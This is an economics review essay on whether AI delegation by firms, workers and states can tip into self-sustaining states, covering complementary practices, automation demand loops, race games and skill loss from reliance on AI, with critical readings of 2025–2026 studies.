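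Delegation can grow a lot while people still sign the work. A valuer who signs 20 AI-written reports an hour has delegated the judgement and kept only the formality of signing. This halfway practice might make it easier to drop the signature later, as intermediate conventions sometimes made change easier in experiments with AI agents. It might also last because it satisfies everyone.

People can often hide their use of AI in written work. A consultant who expects clients to object can use AI and say nothing, which keeps the benefit and avoids most of the penalty. Use may then spread gradually while the norm against it appears intact. Open use, however, could tip, since each consultant who admits to using AI makes it safer for the next to do so. The poll in the colour experiment suggests this might happen quickly once people learn what others prefer, but it would change what consultants say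 about their work much more than how much of it they delegate.

Researchers could test for such norms by measuring the penalty directly. They could show mock jurors the same missed tumour and vary only the share of hospitals said to use AI. If the damages awarded against a hospital that relied on AI barely fell as that share rose, fear of liability might still deter hospitals from using AI, but it could not create two stable states.

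## Do complementary practices inside a firm create two stable ways of working?

A firm can get stuck at a low delegation share (here, the fraction of its own tasks that rely on AI) even if it ignores other firms. AI that drafts an insurance decision in seconds saves little if the draft then waits three days for a committee. Removing the committee also saves little while people still take a week to write each draft.

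Two practices are complements if adopting one raises the gain from adopting the other. Milgrom and Roberts (1994), in *Complementarities and Systems*, give the formal version. Let u and v be two ways of working, each described by how much of every practice it contains. Write u ∧ v for the combination that takes the lower level of each practice, and u ∨ v for the one that takes the higher. Profit f is supermodular, and the practices are complements, if for every u and v

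f(u) − f(u ∧ v) ≤ f(u ∨ v) − f(v)

Suppose u is AI with the old organisation of work and v is redesigned work without AI. Then u ∧ v has neither AI nor redesigned work, and u ∨ v has both. The left side is the gain from adding AI without redesigning work, and the right side is the gain from adding AI once the firm has redesigned its work.

Complementarity explains why firms tend to change many practices together. Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *The Economics of Modern Manufacturing*, applied the idea to manufacturers that were giving up mass production for flexible equipment, more varied products and faster responses to the market. If flexible equipment gets cheaper, a factory buys more of it. A wider product range then becomes more profitable, which justifies buying still more flexible equipment. Each practice therefore changes by more than it would if the others stayed fixed. But a firm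 that always finds its best combination of practices switches as soon as a new one is more profitable, so complementarity alone does not keep it in the old one.

### When each change alone makes things worse

Suppose an insurer's yearly profit, in millions of euros, depends on two choices:

| | Work as before | Redesigned work |
|---|---|---|
| No AI agents | 10 | 7 |
| AI agents | 7 | 12 |

An insurer that starts at 10 and changes one practice at a time loses 3 whichever it changes first, so it goes back. An insurer that changes both reaches 12 and stays there, because it would lose 5 by dropping either practice. Both 10 and 12 are stable, although only 12 is optimal. The insurer stays at 10 because it changes only one practice at a time.

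The complementarity is the gain from AI with redesigned work (5) minus the gain without redesigned work (−3), which is 8. There are two resting points only if each change loses money on its own and the complementarity is larger than either loss. If profit were 10 with neither change, 11 with either one alone and 14 with both, the practices would still be complements, but the insurer would move from 10 to 14 one change at a time.

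Suppose AI improves and adds the same amount to profit in both arrangements that use it. Once the improvement adds more than 3, adopting AI alone yields a profit above 10 and the low resting point disappears. The insurer adopts AI, finds that redesigning its work adds another 5, and ends up with a profit above 15. It would undo these changes only if AI became so much worse or more expensive that the profits from those two arrangements fell more than 5 below their original figures. An insurer that compared all four arrangements at once would switch in either direction at the same point, when those profits were 2 below their original figures. Hysteresis therefore also depends on the insurer changing one practice at a time.

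Firms have reasons to adjust this way. Milgrom and Roberts point out that changing many practices in a coordinated way is difficult, and that performance may be much worse until every change is in place, which can lead managers to abandon the reform. The number of possible combinations also grows quickly with the number of practices, and ten yes-or-no practices already give 1,024. In a model by the management scholar Levinthal, organisations adapt locally among many such combinations, and an organisation's founding form has a lasting effect on the form it reaches.

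### A jump in the best choice

Delegation inside a firm can also jump when the firm has only one stable state. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model production as a sequence of steps. When AI does a single step, a person has to check the result. When AI does several consecutive steps, the person checks only the last one, although an error is more likely.

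Suppose a person needs 10 minutes for each of two consecutive steps, or 20 minutes in total. If AI does either step, checking and repeating failed attempts takes 12 minutes, which raises the total to 22. If AI does both, checking and repeating failed attempts takes 16 minutes in total. This has the same structure as the insurer's profits. A firm that tried AI on one step at a time would keep doing both by hand, because each trial would take longer.

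In Demirer and colleagues' model, the firm picks the cheapest arrangement overall, so it does not get stuck in a worse one. They prove that it can find the cheapest arrangement despite the huge number of possibilities. As AI improves, the firm's best arrangement changes abruptly at certain levels of reliability. If reliability fell again, the firm would change back at the same levels.

Demirer and colleagues tested the model by combining data on the tasks people do with AI and practitioners' records of the order of steps in business processes. They repeated the tests for whole occupations, using an order supplied by a language model. In both datasets, the steps that AI performs are next to one another more often than expected by chance. AI is more likely to do a given type of step in workflows where it also does the neighbouring steps. It does fewer of the steps that suit it when those steps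 are scattered. These patterns support complementarity between neighbouring steps, but we would expect them whether firms compare every arrangement or change one step at a time.

### Early losses in American factories

A firm stays at the low resting point only if adopting AI without the complementary practices reduces its profit. The best evidence of such losses comes from *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a study done with the US Census Bureau. McElheran and colleagues looked for a productivity J-curve, in which productivity falls after a firm adopts a new technology and later rises above its old level. Part of such a fall can be a measurement artefact, because statisticians do not count firms' spending on training and redesign as investment. McElheran and colleagues argue that much of the fall is a real adjustment cost, since AI use also led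 to more half-finished goods on the factory floor.

Three methods gave different estimates of the loss from one standard deviation more AI use. In 2021, plants with that much more AI were 1.33 per cent less productive than otherwise similar plants. Within the same firms, productivity fell by about 2 per cent between 2012 and 2017. The third method used whether plant managers named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier, and gave a loss of about 44 per cent. That figure applies only to plants whose adoption depended on having the expertise, about 3 per cent of the sample, and is valid only if AI expertise has no other connection with a plant's productivity. Most plants probably lost far less, and the estimates vary too widely to show how large the loss usually is.

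The losses were concentrated in plants at least 25 years old, where AI use led to a decline in established management practices. Fewer workers outside management reviewed performance figures or knew the production targets. McElheran and colleagues attribute about half of the older plants' productivity loss to the decline in these practices, compared with a third in their April 2025 draft. An old plant that gives up its whiteboards and targets before the AI works properly is much like the insurer earning 7.

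The plants' later record fits the trap less well. Firms that used AI in 2017 and survived until 2021 grew faster in sales, employment and labour productivity than other firms, although this overstates what a typical adopter can expect because it leaves out the firms that failed. A temporary loss is an investment, and it keeps a firm at the low resting point only if the firm cannot wait or borrow. If our insurer lost 3 a year for two years and then gained 2 a year, it would break even after five years. Owners who demand a return within three years would refuse, but only because they were impatient or short of credit.

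Large companies show a similar dip in profits. In *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) used a language model to score how deeply each company used AI, based on its annual reports from 2016 to 2025. Net profit margins followed a J-curve from no adoption to deep adoption, resembling the sequence 10, 7, 12, but revenue per employee did not differ significantly. Yu and colleagues describe the results as correlations, and many of the deepest adopters are technology companies, which may have high margins for other reasons.

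### Does AI alone now pay?

The factory data predate generative AI, which may be easier to add to existing work. In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 executives, who on average reported gains in labour productivity. Executives may overrate an investment they approved, but their answers give no sign that firms generally lose productivity at first. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) report that 66 per cent of firms that use AI use it to help with existing tasks, and only 2 per cent report cutting jobs because of it. They also find that firms that use AI more broadly tend to perform better.

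If AI benefits a firm without other changes, the insurer's table no longer has a low stable state. *Change and Complementarities in the New Competitive Landscape*, a survey of European firms covering 1992 to 1996, found that adopting the full set of new organisational practices went with high performance, while piecemeal changes brought little benefit, except for information technology. Firms that adopted the full set may have had better managers, but the exception is a precedent for AI because many firms can buy AI as ordinary software.

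The next question is whether firms that have AI go on to redesign their work. *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) reports an experiment with 515 fast-growing startups. All received access to leading AI models, credits to pay for them and technical training. A randomly chosen group also saw case studies of how other firms had reorganised production around AI, while the rest attended workshops on general entrepreneurship (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*). The startups that saw the case studies found 44 per cent more uses for AI, completed 12 per cent more tasks and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. Their demand for outside capital was 39.5 per cent lower, and their demand for labour did not change.

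Both groups had AI, so the experiment compares only the two cells in the bottom row of the insurer's table. It suggests that redesign is worthwhile once a firm has AI, and that many firms do not discover this without help. It cannot show whether AI without redesign is worse than no AI, because it had no group of firms without AI. The largest revenue gains were also among the most successful tenth of startups, and startups have few old routines to dismantle.

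Trying AI agents and a redesigned process together may be getting easier. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that electric power brought its largest gains only after factories changed their layout and the order of work, which took decades because rebuilding a plant was expensive. Trying a new digital workflow costs much less. An insurer could test agents and a new process in one branch, find that the higher rate of delegation is profitable, and extend both changes to its other branches. The low stable state would then last only until someone ran the trial.

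### Many stuck firms

Even if every firm had two resting points, the economy as a whole might have no tipping share. Suppose there are 1,000 insurers like the one in the table, except that their losses from adopting AI without redesigning work are spread evenly from €0 to €6 million. The delegation share is now the fraction of insurers that have done both, and it starts at zero. As AI improves, the insurers with the smallest losses leave the low resting point first. About 167 more insurers switch with each further €1 million that AI adds to profit, so the delegation share rises smoothly even though each insurer switches all at once.

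When AI adds €3 million, half of the insurers have moved. If that improvement is then lost, none of them goes back, because with a complementarity of €8 million even the most reluctant would stay until AI subtracted €2 million. The industry therefore has hysteresis, but one insurer's adoption doesn't lead others to adopt, so a campaign that moved 50 additional insurers would add only those 50 adopters.

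If all 1,000 insurers had the same loss of €3 million, they would all move at the same time, and average delegation would jump even though no insurer had influenced another. A sudden rise in an industry's delegation could therefore come from similar firms reaching the same limit in the same year.

The industry would have a tipping share only if firms affected one another's profits or knowledge. The case studies in the startup experiment are one possible link, since each firm that reorganises successfully gives others an example to copy. Demand is another, if automation by some firms changes what their competitors can earn. The industry average can also rise without any old firm changing, as new firms replace old ones. *AI-Native Firms* (Kim and Koning, 2026) finds that many startups build AI into the product they sell, so they never have to leave the low resting point.

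### Doctors who adopt halfway

Different people in an organisation may control the complementary changes. An AI scribe, which listens to a consultation and writes the notes, saves a doctor time immediately. To see more patients in that time, the clinic also needs new appointment patterns, which no doctor can introduce alone. *The partial adoption trap* (Ercole, 2026) models a population of doctors who can reject a tool, use it within their old routine (partial adoption) or restructure their work around it (genuine adoption). The doctors tend to copy colleagues who do better.

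Partial adoption brings a private benefit bP at a cost cP. Genuine adoption brings a smaller private benefit bG at a higher cost cG, plus a fraction α of a collective benefit B, which appears only when enough doctors have restructured. Full genuine adoption is stable if

αB > (cG − cP) + (bP − bG)

The right side is what a doctor gives up by restructuring. Partial adoption is also stable if bP exceeds cP and partial adoption by everyone does not produce the collective benefit. More precisely, a doctor's share of that benefit must be below the right side when all colleagues adopt partially, and above it when they all restructure.

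Suppose partial use saves a doctor 4 hours a week but takes 1 hour of checking notes. Restructuring saves 2 hours directly but loses 5 to clashes with a booking system built for the old timetable. Before any collective benefit, restructuring is therefore 6 hours worse than partial use. If the doctor's share of the collective benefit is 10 hours, restructuring is worth 7 hours when everyone does it and −3 when nobody else does, compared with 3 for partial use. If the benefit appears abruptly at 60 per cent effective adoption, and each partial user counts as a fifth of a doctor who has restructured, the tipping share is 50 per cent. All doctors use the tool in both stable states, so counting users would not distinguish between them.

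Whether the system has two stable states depends on the doctors' share of the gains, although Ercole describes it as generically bistable. If their share were 5 hours instead of 10, partial adoption would be the only stable state, and a temporary push would have no lasting effect. Doctors may well expect a small share, because the hospital decides how to divide the gains after the doctors have restructured, and in the model it is more tempted to break its promises when the gains are larger.

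The assumption that partial users receive none of the collective benefit is harder to accept, because shorter waiting lists and fewer duplicate tests would help every doctor in the clinic. If partial users received at least 40 per cent of the collective benefit that genuine adopters receive, restructuring would never be the better choice in this example, and the second stable state would disappear.

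Ercole also assumes that the cost of restructuring stays constant until adoption reaches the collective threshold, falls while adoption is above it, and never rises again. On this view, even failed pilots make the next attempt easier. But a clinic that went back to its old timetable would probably have to relearn the new one. Even a cost of zero would not remove the trap in the example, because a doctor who restructured alone would gain 2 hours instead of 3.

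No data support the model yet, but a hospital group could test it. The group could move whole teams to the new appointment pattern in some clinics, persuade only a quarter of the doctors to adopt it in others, and let everyone choose after a year. If there are two stable states, most of the first clinics should keep the new pattern and most of the others should drift back to the old one.

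## Can automation by some firms make automation the best choice for the rest?

Automation can spread through lost wages, even among firms that never copy one another. When a design studio replaces some of its staff with AI, the people who lose their jobs spend less at the local gym, vet and law office. If the law office has too few clients to pay for a full human team, it automates too, and its former staff also cut their spending.

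Banerjee and Wang (2026), in *The Reverse Big Push*, show that this loop can produce two stable states. Their title reverses the "big push" of development economics, in which factories are profitable only if many open together, because each factory's wages create customers for the others. Other economists start from the same loss of customers and also find that firms automate too much, but they find only one equilibrium. The disagreement is about whether a smaller market hurts firms with full human teams more than firms that have automated.

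### Payrolls and customers

Every firm in Banerjee and Wang's model uses AI. Some keep a full human team to work with it, and the others automate, which means that AI replaces part of the team. The delegation share here is the fraction of firms that automate, and n is the fraction that keep a full team. Compared with automating, keeping the team gains a firm

G(n) = κM(n) − dℓw(n)

M is yearly spending in the local market, and κ is the extra margin a full team earns on each euro of that spending. The team has ℓ members who each earn w, and AI can replace a fraction d of them, so automating saves dℓw in payroll. The market grows with n because workers spend a fraction μ of their wages locally.

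Banerjee and Wang assume that κ is positive because each additional client is worth more to a full team, whose members can tailor the work, check it and answer for mistakes. A firm also has to pay its team in a bad year, but pays for AI only when it uses it. A full team is therefore the better choice in a large market, and automation is better in a small one.

Falling wages work against the loop. As firms automate, workers become cheaper, so keeping a team costs less, but those workers also have less to spend. The loop survives if

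κμ(w + Lw′) > dℓw′

where L is local employment and w′ is the rise in the wage when one more person has a job. The left side is what a full team gains from the spending that the extra job brings, and the right side is the rise in the payroll that automating would save.

If this condition holds, G rises with n, and there are three cases. If G is positive even when no other firm keeps a full team, every firm keeps one. If G is negative even when all the others keep theirs, every firm automates. If G is negative when no others keep a full team and positive when all of them do, both outcomes are stable, with a tipping share between them.

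### A range of three percentage points

In Banerjee and Wang's central case, κ is 0.15, μ is 0.61, and the local market is 2.61 times the payroll when all firms keep their teams. Suppose the payroll is €1 million, wages are fixed, and AI can replace 37.5 per cent of a team. Automating then saves a firm €375,000 a year. If all other firms keep their teams, a full team earns the firm an extra €391,500, so it is €16,500 better off keeping its team. If all the others automate, the market shrinks by about 9 per cent and the extra earnings fall to about €357,200, so the firm is about €17,800 better off automating. Automating becomes the better choice when more than 48 per cent of firms automate.

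Both outcomes are stable only if AI can replace between 35.9 and 39.2 per cent of a team. With weaker feedback the range is 18.7 to 19.4 per cent, and with stronger feedback it is 55.1 to 63.0 per cent. Flexible wages narrow the first range from 3.3 percentage points to 2.7, 2.0 and 1.2 as the wage response strengthens. At the strongest response, a 10 per cent fall in employment cuts wages by about 1.5 per cent.

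Banerjee and Wang make clear that these figures are illustrations, not estimates. The ratio of revenue to payroll comes from the US census of professional services, and μ comes from research on how many local jobs one new job supports. But κ is a scenario value based on typical profit margins, and the location of the range depends heavily on it. If κ were 0.137 instead of 0.15, the range would run from 33.0 to 35.8 per cent and would not overlap with the original range.

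An industry could also pass through such a narrow range quickly. If the fraction of a team that AI can replace rose by five percentage points a year, the industry would cross the central range in about eight months. Firms would all automate when the fraction reached 39.2 per cent and would rebuild their teams only if it fell below 35.9 per cent. This gap between the two thresholds is hysteresis, although with identical firms the recovery rate does not fall before they switch.

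The central range would shrink further, to 1.7 points, if laid-off workers quickly replaced half of their lost earnings at other local employers. Banerjee and Wang add that when firms look ahead, their expectations about other firms' later choices can decide the outcome for a range of starting points.

### When firms differ

Identical firms are the easiest case for two stable states. Suppose instead that each firm has its own additional cost of keeping a full team, and let F(g) be the share of firms whose additional cost is at most g. The fraction that keep their teams then satisfies

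n = F(G(n))

This can have several solutions between 0 and 1 only if, somewhere in that range,

f(G(n)) · G′(n) > 1

where f is the density of the additional costs. The left side is the number of other firms that keep their teams because one more firm does, so this is the same requirement as in the earlier models.

The condition for two stable states is very demanding here. In the central example, the choices of all other firms together change the gain from keeping a team by only about €34,300, or 3.4 per cent of payroll. If the additional costs follow a bell curve, the condition holds only if their standard deviation is below about 1.4 per cent of payroll. Even with the stronger feedback, the limit is only about 3.4 per cent.

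Real firms almost certainly differ by more than that. Banerjee and Wang report that revenue is 2.43 times payroll in accounting and 3.15 times in advertising. With a κ of 0.15, a full team's extra earnings would equal 36 per cent of payroll in accounting and 47 per cent in advertising. The gap between the two industries is about three times the effect of all other firms' choices.

The feedback would still amplify automation. If additional costs were spread evenly over a range of €100,000, the slope would be 0.34, so every two firms that automated for their own reasons would lead about one more to automate. But there would be only one stable state.

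### Automation that pays whatever others do

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, model the same loss of customers but find only one equilibrium. In their model, N identical firms each choose what fraction of their own tasks to automate. Each automated task saves a firm s in wages but reduces customers' spending by ℓ, because laid-off workers buy less. All the firms share that loss, so the firm that automates bears only ℓ/N of it. The cost of integrating AI rises with each further task, at a rate k. The best fraction for a single firm is

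(s − ℓ/N)/k

whereas the fraction that would maximise the firms' combined profit is

(s − ℓ)/k

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas give an example in which AI costs 30 per cent of the wage, laid-off workers recover 30 per cent of their income, and workers spend half their income in the industry. With many competitors, each firm automates twice as much as would be best for all of them, and both workers and owners lose.

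Other firms' choices do not appear in the formula for a single firm's best choice. When other firms automate, the firm loses revenue, but its best choice stays the same, so the slope is zero. If wages can fall, the slope is negative, because automation elsewhere makes workers cheaper and reduces the saving from replacing them.

The two models disagree because of κ. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas assume that a task yields the same output whether a person or AI does it, so a shrinking market costs a firm the same revenue either way. This amounts to setting κ to zero. Their assumption seems more natural for routine work such as processing invoices, while Banerjee and Wang's seems more natural for work where clients pay for advice and accountability. As AI gets better at the second kind of work, κ should fall, weakening the case for two stable states.

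Both models also assume that automation reduces spending. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) shows that automation can raise or lower consumption, depending on productivity gains, retraining and who owns the profits. A rough comparison with US data puts the current economy near the boundary between the two cases. If spending rose as firms automated, a positive κ would make full teams more attractive, and the loop would restrain automation.

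### A dilemma and a coordination game

A prisoner's dilemma is a game in which each player does better by defecting no matter what the other does, but both would do better if neither defected. In a coordination game, the best choice depends on what the other player does. The table shows one firm's profit when two identical firms each decide whether to automate. The dilemma uses Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's formula without integration costs, and the coordination game is an invented example loosely based on Banerjee and Wang.

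| Game | This firm's choice | Profit if the other keeps its team | Profit if the other automates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemma | Keep the team | 10 | 8 |
| Dilemma | Automate | 11 | 9 |
| Coordination game | Keep the team | 10 | 7 |
| Coordination game | Automate | 9 | 8 |

In the dilemma, automating adds 1 to a firm's profit whatever its rival does, so the only stable outcome is that both automate. Each then earns 9 instead of the 10 it would earn if both kept their teams. In the coordination game, a firm earns 1 less if it doesn't match its rival's choice, whether the rival automates or keeps its team. Both automating and both keeping their teams are therefore stable, and which one occurs can depend on what the firms did before.

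An observer who knew only that two firms had automated and had disappointing profits could not tell whether they were in a coordination game, which has a second stable state they could return to, or in a game where automation by both is the only stable state.

*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) uses a prisoner's dilemma to explain why people might stop checking what AI produces. Here the delegation share is the fraction of users who accept AI output with little or no checking. Skipping the check saves each user effort whatever the others do, but errors then spread through work that everyone relies on. Hila calls the result sociotechnical lock-in. With these payoffs, however, unchecked delegation is the only equilibrium, so it doesn't depend on early choices. If checking became easy enough to be worthwhile for each user, people would start checking again without any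 push past a tipping share.

Hila also attributes lock-in to careful users falling behind once most others delegate without checking. This adoption threshold could produce two stable states. In Hila's formula, the benefit of delegating is the quality of the output divided by the effort it takes, plus a gain for each other person who delegates. Unchecked errors reduce quality as more people delegate, so delegation reinforces itself only while that gain outweighs the decline in quality. Hila offers no data on either effect, so it remains unclear whether this lock-in involves two stable states.

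### Telling the two apart

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose checking whether profits fall during mass layoffs, since cost-saving technology normally raises profits. Falling profits could show that firms are destroying one another's demand, but would not distinguish between the two games, because profits can fall in both.

A better test is a fall in local spending that has nothing to do with AI, such as the closure of a military base. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's formula, outside spending has no effect on how much a firm automates, but in Banerjee and Wang's model, the smaller market should push some firms with full teams to automate. Researchers could compare automation by service firms in affected and unaffected towns, allowing for any fall in wages. More automation in the affected towns would show that κ is above zero, but researchers would still need to measure whether the feedback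 is strong enough for two stable states.

Temporary policies offer a more direct test. In the coordination example with 37.5 per cent displacement, a subsidy of slightly more than €17,800 a year per full team would persuade automated firms to rebuild their teams. The government could end it once more than 52 per cent of firms had full teams, provided firms did not expect the others to automate again. *Technology Adoption and Optimal Policy* (Alvarez, Buera and Trachter, 2026) likewise finds that a temporary policy can move an economy out of a trap when adopters strongly reinforce one another. In the dilemma, firms would automate again as soon as the subsidy ended. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas therefore recommend a tax of ℓ(1 − 1/N) on each automated task. The tax would have to last as long as laid-off workers' lost income reduced demand.

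Survey experiments on firms' AI plans also offer evidence, because in a pure dilemma a firm should respond to news about its rivals only if the news changes its view of AI itself. Cullen and colleagues found no clear response for AI among the Italian firms they surveyed, which fits a dilemma. Baumann and colleagues found a purely domestic response, which would fit a loop through local spending but also ordinary competition or learning. Neither team asked whether firms would replace their staff.

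### Rival firms and rival states

Competition between firms usually looks more like a prisoner's dilemma than a coordination problem. An insurer that can automate claims processing at a third of the cost saves that money whether or not its rivals automate. Rivals that undercut its prices may give it another reason to automate, but it rarely needs them to go first. Exceptions are likely where courts or clients penalise a firm for being unusual, or where human service earns much more in a prosperous market.

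*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) notes that threats of retaliation and promises of reciprocity can make a repeated prisoner's dilemma resemble a stag hunt, a coordination game in which both players do best by cooperating but neither wants to cooperate alone. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas doubt that such threats and promises would restrain automation, because firms cannot easily observe how much their rivals automate, there are often too many firms to punish a defector, and punishment cannot undo an investment a rival has already made.

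Rivalry between states is harder to classify because the classification depends on what a state gains by moving first. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of scenarios for testing AI models, presents a race between two states to build autonomous weapons as a prisoner's dilemma. The scenario assumes that a state gains a decisive military edge if it accelerates while its rival holds back, so it is not evidence about real states.

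*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would be so dangerous that each state should prefer to hold back if the other does. If one raced, the other would do better to race too, so both racing and both holding back are equilibria. The argument depends on the danger being large for the winner of the race as well as the loser.

The AI race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) is dangerous but is not a coordination game, because unsafe development gives each player a higher payoff in every round whatever the other does. If there were no risk of disaster, two players who always chose it would have an expected total of 68 each, compared with 59 each for two who always played safe. Once the risk exceeds about 13 per cent over the whole race, both would do better by always playing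 safe, but each still has an incentive to choose unsafe development in every round.

Most public services face no such race. A ministry that lets AI assess benefit claims gains about the same whether or not a neighbouring country does so. Military decisions are the most likely exception, since a force that waits for human approval may be too slow against one that does not. If each side would keep human approval as long as the other did, they could remain in either state, with human approval or without it. If each would drop it to gain an advantage even while the other kept it, only a lasting change in the payoffs, such as inspections with penalties, would keep people in charge.

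## How could skill loss make delegation self-sustaining?

A claims assessor starts letting AI draft her decisions on busy days. With less practice, she drafts more slowly, so using AI looks better by comparison and she begins to use it on quiet days too. A few years later, she may rely on AI for work she used to do better without it, even though the AI has not improved and nobody has pressured her.

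This loop can run without competitors, norms or lost customers. Unlike the earlier mechanisms, it also reduces the ability to work without AI. An insurer that dropped AI could usually hire people who knew the work, but an assessor who drops AI must rely on whatever skill she has left.

Like any positive feedback, the loop can be too weak to create two stable states. Several models published in 2026 show when it is strong enough. The delegation share is the fraction of a person's tasks that go to AI in models of one person, and the fraction of people who rely on AI in models of a population.

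### Reliance that follows performance

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model a learner who faces many similar tasks. The learner's skill θ runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best possible performance, and p is the share of tasks the learner delegates to an AI with skill θₐ:

dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ)[(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

dp/dt = κp(1 − p)[(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²]

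In the skill equation, practice on the tasks the learner still does raises skill, delegation lowers it, and Δ sets how strongly delegation lowers it. In the delegation equation, the two squares measure how badly the learner and the AI perform, so delegation grows whenever the AI performs better than the learner. The constant κ sets how fast the learner reacts.

If the learner always delegates the same share p of tasks, skill settles at (1 − p)/(1 − p + Δp), whatever it was at the start. With Δ = 2, someone who delegates a quarter of the tasks ends with a skill of 0.6, and someone who delegates half ends with 0.33. Skill loss by itself therefore gives only one stable skill level for each share.

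When delegation responds to performance, there are two stable states, one in which the learner does every task with full skill and one in which the learner delegates every task and has no skill. A learner who starts out exactly as skilled as the AI ends up in the second state if they initially delegate more than a certain share of tasks. That share is 33 per cent when both have a skill of 0.5 and 11 per cent when both have a skill of 0.8, so better AI enlarges the set of starting points that lead to low skill. Huang and Vishnoi prove that for any learner who starts with less than full skill and delegates at least a little, there is some AI skill below 1 at which their starting point is on the edge of that set.

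Skill loss is easy to miss at first because a learner weaker than the AI can do better with it for a while before falling behind an identical learner who never used it. In simulations, this reversal can come much later if the AI is more capable.

The two states depend heavily on the delegation equation, in which any lasting difference in performance, however small, eventually moves every task. Suppose instead that the assessor delegates a type of claim only if AI handles it better than she does. Let AI's skill be spread evenly from 0.4 to 0.9 across types of claim, and let full reliance lower her own skill by 0.3, with partial reliance lowering it proportionally. Each extra percentage point of delegation then lowers her skill enough to make AI the better choice for another 0.6 per cent of claims. This slope of 0.6 is below 1, so there is only one stable state. Two stable states would require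 her potential skill loss to exceed the range of AI's skill across her tasks, which is 0.5 here. Huang and Vishnoi let AI's performance vary between tasks, but their learner does not choose which tasks to delegate, so the variation changes only the AI's average error.

### Availability instead of quality

*Competitive and Complementary Tools* (Krakauer, 2026) also models one user, but here the change is driven by the tool's availability. The temptation to use the tool rises steeply once the user's competence falls below a threshold. With the model's baseline settings, a well-trained user's competence collapses when availability passes 0.87 of its maximum, and recovers only when availability falls below 0.38. At an availability of 0.6, competence settles at 0.99 if it starts above 0.67, and at 0.19 if it starts below. If the skill is hard enough to acquire and maintain, the collapse and recovery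 points merge, and competence declines without a sudden drop as availability rises.

Krakauer concludes that a sufficiently opaque tool, such as satellite navigation, destroys competence however skilled the user was. This follows from the questionable assumption that the share of the tool's workings a user can reconstruct sets a ceiling on competence, even for steps the user performs alone. Under this assumption, a navigator above the ceiling would get worse by finding every route unaided. Krakauer avoids this case by starting nobody above the ceiling and limiting the model to people who always work with tools, but the conclusion is about expert navigators who learned from maps.

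Krakauer rates the evidence as strong for two parts of the model, the decay of unused skills and the tendency of reliance in one task to spread to the next. He rates the evidence for the two stable states as indirect. It comes mainly from accounts of pilots who fly by hand less, lose confidence and then use the autopilot more.

### A critical capability of 0.85

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, add peer pressure. In their equations, H is human capability, D is the delegation share and K is the capability of AI:

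dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD²(1 − D)

People learn at rate α on the tasks they keep and forget at rate β on those they delegate. The small number ε lets them relearn a skill they have lost completely, though slowly at first. They delegate more when AI is more capable than they are, and the last term adds pressure from colleagues who already delegate.

Peer pressure can make people delegate work that they still do better than AI. But it doesn't change the level of AI capability, K, at which the skilled state disappears, because nobody in that state delegates, so there is nobody to copy. When a few people try AI, delegation spreads only if K is above 1, the capability of a full expert. The equations therefore have two stable states for every K below 1.

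Park and colleagues base their critical K value of 0.85 on simulations of 100 people with random disturbances. Average human capability was 0.59 when K was 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90 and 0.05 at 0.95. They call the steepest point of this decline the critical threshold, and explain that the disturbances push people across the tipping boundary before the skilled state has disappeared.

That explanation is plausible, but it means that 0.85 depends as much on how the simulation was set up as on AI. Larger disturbances or runs longer than 200 time steps would give people more chances to cross, so the steepest point should come at a lower capability. Changing other settings already moves it between about 0.82 and 0.92. The steepest point is not a fold point, so the skilled state could still exist at higher capabilities.

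Park and colleagues nevertheless compare it with real AI systems. They divide each system's scores on tests of general knowledge, programming, medicine and law by human scores, and average the results. GPT-4 reaches 0.86 in March 2023 and GPT-4.1 reaches 0.96 in April 2025. By this measure, AI would have passed the threshold years ago. But exam scores are a poor measure of K for whole jobs. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, a test in which AI agents attempt real paid freelance projects. The best agent at the time matched a human professional on only 2.5 per cent of them.

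The simulated remedies are also weaker than they sound. When K is 0.9, requiring people to do a fifth of their tasks without AI raises the capability they keep by 92 per cent, but only from 0.16 to 0.31. They still lose more than two-thirds of what an expert can do.

### A fit to school test scores

Park and colleagues' main empirical test uses mathematics scores from PISA, an international school test, for 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. They had no figures for delegation, so they used each country's rate of internet adoption instead. With three parameters shared by all countries, their model accounts for 94.6 per cent of the variation in the 102 scores.

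Even a perfect fit would not be evidence of two stable states. The fit takes the delegation share, D, from the internet figures and uses only the capability equation, so it leaves out the effect that creates bistability, in which a fall in scores leads to more delegation. For any fixed D, the capability equation has a single stable level, as in Huang and Vishnoi's case of constant delegation.

Internet access is also a weak measure of delegation, because pupils may use it to copy answers or to watch lessons, and nearly all of the period came before chatbots. Anything else that changed while the internet spread could produce the same pattern, and Park and colleagues accept that their analysis cannot establish a cause.

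The close fit is less impressive than it looks, because much of the variation in PISA scores comes from lasting differences between countries. To follow each country over time, the equation needs that country's starting level, and three shared parameters cannot supply 15 different starting levels. Park and colleagues prefer their model because it has the lowest score on a measure that penalises extra parameters. It scores 521, compared with 541 and 547 for two simpler curves fitted country by country. Counting the 15 starting levels as parameters would add about 69 and could raise their model's score to 590, which is worse than both simpler curves.

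The fitted learning rate is also hard to interpret. At 0.013 a year, a population with no mathematical capability and no delegation would need about 350 years to reach half of its potential. Children learn much faster than that, so the rate must describe slow changes in national averages. It cannot support Park and colleagues' warning that a society might need centuries of practice to recover from a decade of delegation.

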